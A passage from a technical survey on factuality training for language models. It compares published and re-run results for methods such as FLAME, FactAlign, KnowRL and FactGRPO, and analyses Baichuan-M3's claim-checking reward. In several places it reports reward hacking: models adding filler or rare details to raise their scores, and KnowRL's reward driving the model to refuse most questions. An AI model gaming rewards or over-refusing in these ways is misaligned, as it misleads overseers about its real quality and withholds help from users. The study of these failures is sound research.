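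The method uses VeriScore to label each sentence of a model's reasoning as reliable, unreliable or not verifiable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer so that its facts come only from reliable sentences. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%. Supervised fine-tuning on about 5,000 such examples teaches the model to write the labels in its reasoning and to answer accordingly. Smaller models then get a second stage, distillation, in which a larger trained model guides them token by token on their own responses.

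The study compares this with GRPO on two earlier rewards: VeriScore precision with detail and relevance terms, and Binary RAR. Recall and F1 follow the F1@K formulas, and all figures are averages over five tests.

| Training | Qwen3-4B precision / recall / F1 | Qwen3-8B precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 / 75.0 / 60.6 | 60.2 / 79.4 / 65.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore reward | 55.5 / 73.4 / 59.9 | 60.3 / 78.0 / 65.2 |
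| GRPO, Binary RAR | 54.9 / 73.2 / 59.7 | 62.7 / 76.2 / 65.8 |
| Calibration-aware examples | 64.1 / 68.7 / 63.2 | 70.8 / 73.1 / 69.1 |
| + distillation | 65.0 / 73.1 / 66.1 | 69.7 / 76.8 / 70.6 |

Both Qwen models gained about ten points of precision from the examples and lost about six points of recall. Distillation recovered more than half of the lost recall. By contrast, training Qwen3-8B to refuse whole questions it was likely to get wrong cut its F1 to 30.2. The answers also became much shorter, by 63% for Qwen3-8B. Recall is capped at 1 and does not measure the loss of supported claims beyond $K$, so readers may have lost more detail than the table shows.

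The two rewards did much worse here than in earlier work. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Binary RAR, its hallucination rate on biographies fell by 30 points. In this study, its precision on biographies instead dropped from 30.7% to 29.6%. The baselines may have had less training or less suitable settings, so the table is weak evidence that learning from examples beats a well-tuned reward.

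The study uses "helpfulness" to mean the recall in the table, which counts supported claims without checking whether they answer the question. GPT-5 carried out the VeriScore checks in the tests. Both had also been used to prepare the training data, VeriScore to label sentences and GPT-5 to rewrite answers. In a separate chatbot test, the trained models did better in most comparisons of fluency, coherence and accuracy, but the test did not assess completeness.

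## An independent comparison of factuality methods (October 2026)

The teams that designed these methods also produced most of the evidence for them, and each team chose its own starting model, questions and verifier. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes itself as the first independent reproduction of five of them: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and a method it calls FactGRPO. The researchers first repeated each method in its original setting, then applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on the same questions. None of the published results fully replicated, and on the common test almost nothing beat the model without factuality training.

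FactGRPO, the online method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, uses a reward that combines precision, detail and relevance. The released code and the paper's headline model both give detail zero weight, so their rewards are the same, although the comparison lists the zero weight as a departure from the paper.

### Re-runs in the original settings

| Method | Measure | Published gain (points) | Gain in the re-run (points) |
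|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME, Llama-2 70B | Biography precision, compared with the standard recipe | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| FactAlign, released Llama model | F1@100 on LongFact | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| KnowRL, released model | SimpleQA accuracy, leaving out refusals | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies / Alpaca Fact | 21.2 / 19.5 | 1.1 / 2.8 |
| FAITH, without its retrieval stage | Precision on questions it expects to know | 1.2 | 0.3 |

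FactAlign has the best evidence of a real improvement. The researchers scored the released model and its starting model side by side on 190 prompts. Supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 per answer, and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in F1@100 runs from 1.3 to 4.2 points. Scoring the two models together matters because two evaluations of a single model on 64 prompts differed by 1.5 points. When the researchers retrained Gemma themselves, without the general preference data, it lost 2.6 points. Its answers became shorter and less repetitive, but they contained more claims per hundred words, and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones.

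The FactGRPO figures appear to come from a first run that left out the relevance term. A second run included the term and scored 0.9 points below the untrained model on biography precision.

FAITH compares short answers with reference answers instead of checking atomic claims, and it takes into account whether the model seems able to answer correctly. Its supervised examples are so short that the average biography shrank from 274 words to three.

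### KnowRL's claim checks and its reward for declining

KnowRL is the only method in the table whose published score rose by more in the re-run, but the score is misleading. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, trained reasoning models on short factual questions with the reward

$$R=r_{\text{format}}+r_{\text{correct}}+r_{\text{fact}}$$

The first term is +1 or −1, depending on whether the response has the required format. The second is the score for answering or declining described earlier, which includes +1 for a refusal. The third is the share of atomic claims in the model's chain of thought that Wikipedia supports.

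On 300 SimpleQA questions, a 7B DeepSeek model's wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% after training, while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. These percentages imply five correct answers both before and after training, so the whole reduction in hallucination on this test came from refusing more often.

Ren and colleagues also trained the model with parts of the reward:

| Reward | SimpleQA, wrong / declined | ChineseSimpleQA, wrong / declined |
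|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0% / 24.0% | 74.3% / 20.0% |
| Format and claim checks | 80.7% / 17.3% | 75.3% / 17.3% |
| Format and correctness | 60.7% / 37.3% | 41.0% / 55.0% |
| All three | 57.7% / 40.7% | 58.3% / 35.0% |

Claim checks without the correctness term did not reduce wrong answers on either test. Adding them to the correctness term lowered wrong answers by three points on SimpleQA but raised them by 17 points on the Chinese version. Most of the reduction in wrong answers evidently came from the reward for declining to answer. When Ren and colleagues changed that reward from +1 to −1, wrong answers on SimpleQA went back up to 78.7%. KnowRL is thus weak evidence that rewarding supported claims in a chain of thought makes the final answer more accurate.

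The model that Ren and colleagues released is far more cautious than these figures suggest. In the re-run, it declined 93.0% of 500 SimpleQA questions and answered two correctly, while its starting model declined 10.2% and answered nine correctly. Its reported accuracy was still higher than the starting model's, because that measure counts only the questions a model answers.

The re-run also revealed a bug in the released code. The code omits the tag that opens the chain of thought, so the claim extractor finds an average of 5.3 claims per response instead of 11.8, and none in two fifths of responses. Fixing the bug restored the factuality signal, but training still collapsed into refusals.

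On free-form prompts, only the verdict on the answer can distinguish one response from another, because the other two reward terms don't vary. The format term is constant because the Llama model in the common comparison never writes the expected tags. The factuality term depends on looking up Wikipedia pages by title, and an open question has no title to look up.

### Short answers on the common benchmark

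For the common benchmark, the researchers trained Llama with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. GPT-4o graded short answers to 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and 817 from TruthfulQA. In the table, wrong answers are those that were neither correct nor refusals.

| Model | SimpleQA, correct / wrong / declined | TruthfulQA, correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
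| Untrained | 3.4% / 15.4% / 81.2% | 41.6% / 47.6% / 10.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% / 11.7% / 85.1% | 42.4% / 46.8% / 10.8% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% / 15.5% / 81.3% | 43.5% / 45.4% / 11.1% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% / 14.6% / 82.2% | 40.3% / 47.3% / 12.4% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% / 53.4% / 41.4% | 23.1% / 40.1% / 36.8% |
| FAITH | 4.9% / 95.1% / 0.0% | 17.0% / 80.1% / 2.9% |

FactGRPO has the highest accuracy on SimpleQA because it attempted many more questions, but its wrong answers more than tripled. A user who wants fewer false statements would prefer the untrained model. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO's number of correct answers fell by almost half.

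Neither change came from the claim reward. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model already scored 5.4% on SimpleQA and 23.6% on TruthfulQA. Reinforcement learning then turned 38 TruthfulQA answers from wrong to right and 42 from right to wrong. The supervised examples had taught the model to write long answers, almost five times the original length on SimpleQA, and the reward did little to change their length.

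All four tests on the common benchmark measure factuality, so the comparison does not measure maths, coding or general instruction-following under equal conditions. Its only evidence on helpfulness is the low win rate in the separate re-run of FLAME.

### Filler claims and relevance-filtered scores

For long answers, the researchers used about 490 biographies and 250 Alpaca Fact prompts and scored the answers with VeriScore. They also had a language model label each claim as relevant to the prompt or not. They call supported but irrelevant claims filler claims. Under the relevance filter, a supported claim earns credit only if it is relevant.

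| Model | Biographies: supported claims, all / relevant | Precision, before / after filter | Alpaca Fact: supported claims, all / relevant | Precision, before / after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 / 10.6 | 35.1% / 28.3% | 19.9 / 15.9 | 61.8% / 49.1% |
| FLAME | 10.6 / 9.7 | 33.8% / 29.4% | 18.2 / 14.5 | 62.1% / 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 / 10.4 | 34.3% / 28.4% | 18.1 / 14.4 | 59.8% / 48.4% |
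| KnowRL | 11.3 / 10.0 | 28.1% / 23.7% | 20.8 / 16.9 | 58.2% / 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 / 9.0 | 34.2% / 30.1% | 17.6 / 13.2 | 62.4% / 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.4 / 0.4 | 37.4% / 37.2% | 0.1 / 0.1 | 10.1% / 9.7% |

FAITH leads on biographies only because its answers usually contain one claim or none. The filter changes the ranking of the other models. On biographies, the untrained model falls from first to fourth and FactGRPO rises from third to first. On Alpaca Fact, FactGRPO falls from first to a tie for last with KnowRL. Most of the score gaps between these models are not statistically significant.

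Apart from FAITH's artefact, the only significant gain over the untrained model is FactGRPO's filtered F1@20 on biographies, 34.2 against 32.5. This gain was no longer significant when the researchers set $K$ to 23 instead of 20, where 23 was the median claim count after they added the second FactGRPO run to the pool.

Every model that answers at length included filler claims in 36% to 46% of its biographies. The researchers link this to reward hacking, because FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of filler claims in a response. The relevance term can subtract at most 0.1 from the reward, which is less than a response can gain in precision from many true but off-topic claims. In the second run, the judge preferred the trained model's answer about a third of the time, so the term added an average of 0.03 to a reward of about 0.3.

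This shows that the reward can be hacked this way, but the trained model had barely begun to do it. Subtracting the relevant supported claims from all supported claims gives the number of filler claims, which falls from 1.4 per biography for the untrained model to 1.1 for FactGRPO. On Alpaca Fact it rises from 4.0 to 4.4. That slight increase, in answers with fewer supported claims overall, is the only hint that training encouraged filler, and the untrained model already produced most of it.

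The true numbers are probably lower still. When two of the researchers checked the language model's labels, they found that 99% of its "relevant" labels were correct, but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones were. Some of the claims counted as filler are therefore information that a reader might want.

The researchers also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers above those of FLAME's own model. FactGRPO's reward scored its own model's answers highest, but only because all the others failed its format check. The researchers conclude that the rewards credit length, format or brevity instead of factuality. That fairly describes how the rewards behaved in this comparison, but a format mismatch is little evidence of how well a reward ranks answers in the right format, as it does in training.

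### Why the re-runs may understate the methods

The FactGRPO run lasted 400 steps, about 11% of the original training, and used two or three GPUs. The average reward in successive blocks of 80 steps was 0.704, 0.704, 0.686, 0.741 and 0.718, which is flat given how much it varied between batches. Because the policy did not learn to raise its reward, the run cannot show whether a higher reward makes answers more or less factual. For the same reason, the comparison provides little evidence that online and offline training perform alike.

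Short training does not fully explain the smaller gain, though. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported that supervised fine-tuning alone raised precision from 25.9% to 36.5% on biographies and from 60.2% to 70.1% on Alpaca Fact. The re-run used their released examples for this stage, but precision barely changed, going from 35.1% to 35.3% on biographies and from 61.8% to 61.6% on Alpaca Fact. Much of the shortfall therefore arose before reinforcement learning began. Neither study establishes the cause. LoRA might be responsible, or the two groups may have run VeriScore differently, since the same untrained model scored nine points higher on biographies in the re-run.

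The common benchmark also puts FLAME at a disadvantage, because FLAME relies on a model's own answers to fact-based questions. Here the researchers instead trained Llama 3.1 on answers written by people and by the older Llama-2 70B.

They trained each method once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. Replacing GPT-4o with an open model as the judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades, but the large losses for FactGRPO and FAITH remained. When they checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, FactGRPO's precision was significantly higher than the untrained model's. Only one of the five teams they contacted had replied. The FAITH team later sent the missing data for its retrieval stage and confirmed that the matching configuration was lost.

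The comparison does show that these gains are hard to obtain from the published materials on a modest budget. With almost 500 biographies, the test could detect a difference of less than two points in F1@20, so an improvement of the size Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported would have been obvious.

### What developers disclose about training

AI developers report claim-level factuality more readily as a test result than as a training method. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that OpenAI's internal evaluation found 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than with GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts, but this result does not show how OpenAI trained the model. OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 preview describes the sources and filtering of the training data. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) refers to a "unified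 verifier system" that produces rewards. Neither description shows whether training includes claim checks.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), the technical report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, reports that the previous version was trained on rubrics and learned to gain points by adding rare clinical details, which increased the risk of hallucination. For the new version, the developers added a claim checker to the reward. A small model, trained to imitate GPT-5, extracts the claims, and a search agent compares them with sources such as clinical guidelines.

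To save time, the system stores earlier verdicts and reuses them for claims with the same wording or a similar meaning. Late in training, stored verdicts covered about 80% of claims and cut outside searches by roughly 85%. The developers acknowledge that the system can treat claims that differ only in dosage as the same, which is a serious error in medicine.

The factuality term, $R_{\text{fact}}$, is minus the weighted share of claims that the checker refutes or cannot confirm. The system first merges claims with nearly the same meaning, so a model gains nothing by repeating a safe fact in new words. It can still reduce the penalty for an error by adding distinct but trivial facts. The weights are meant to penalize errors in central statements more, but each weight is the claim's similarity to the closest sentence in the response, so a trivial claim that closely matches its own sentence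 would also get a high weight.

The developers also wanted to stop the penalty from making the model too cautious, so they apply it in full only to answers that already do well on the rubric:

$$R=R_{\text{task}}+\lambda R_{\text{fact}},\qquad \lambda=\sigma\!\left(10\cdot\frac{R_{\text{task}}-0.85}{0.2}\right)$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ is the rubric score, from 0 to 1. The multiplier $\lambda$ is below 0.01 at a rubric score of 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85 and above 0.99 at 0.95. False claims in a weak answer therefore barely lower its reward while the model is still learning the task.

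When two answers have the same share of unsupported claims, the formula can lead training to favour the one with the lower rubric score. For example, if 40% of an answer's claims, by weight, lack support, a rubric score of 0.75 gives a total reward of 0.75, but a rubric score of 0.95 gives only 0.55. This reversal can occur whenever the unsupported share is above 8%, because the penalty then grows faster than the rubric score around the midpoint.
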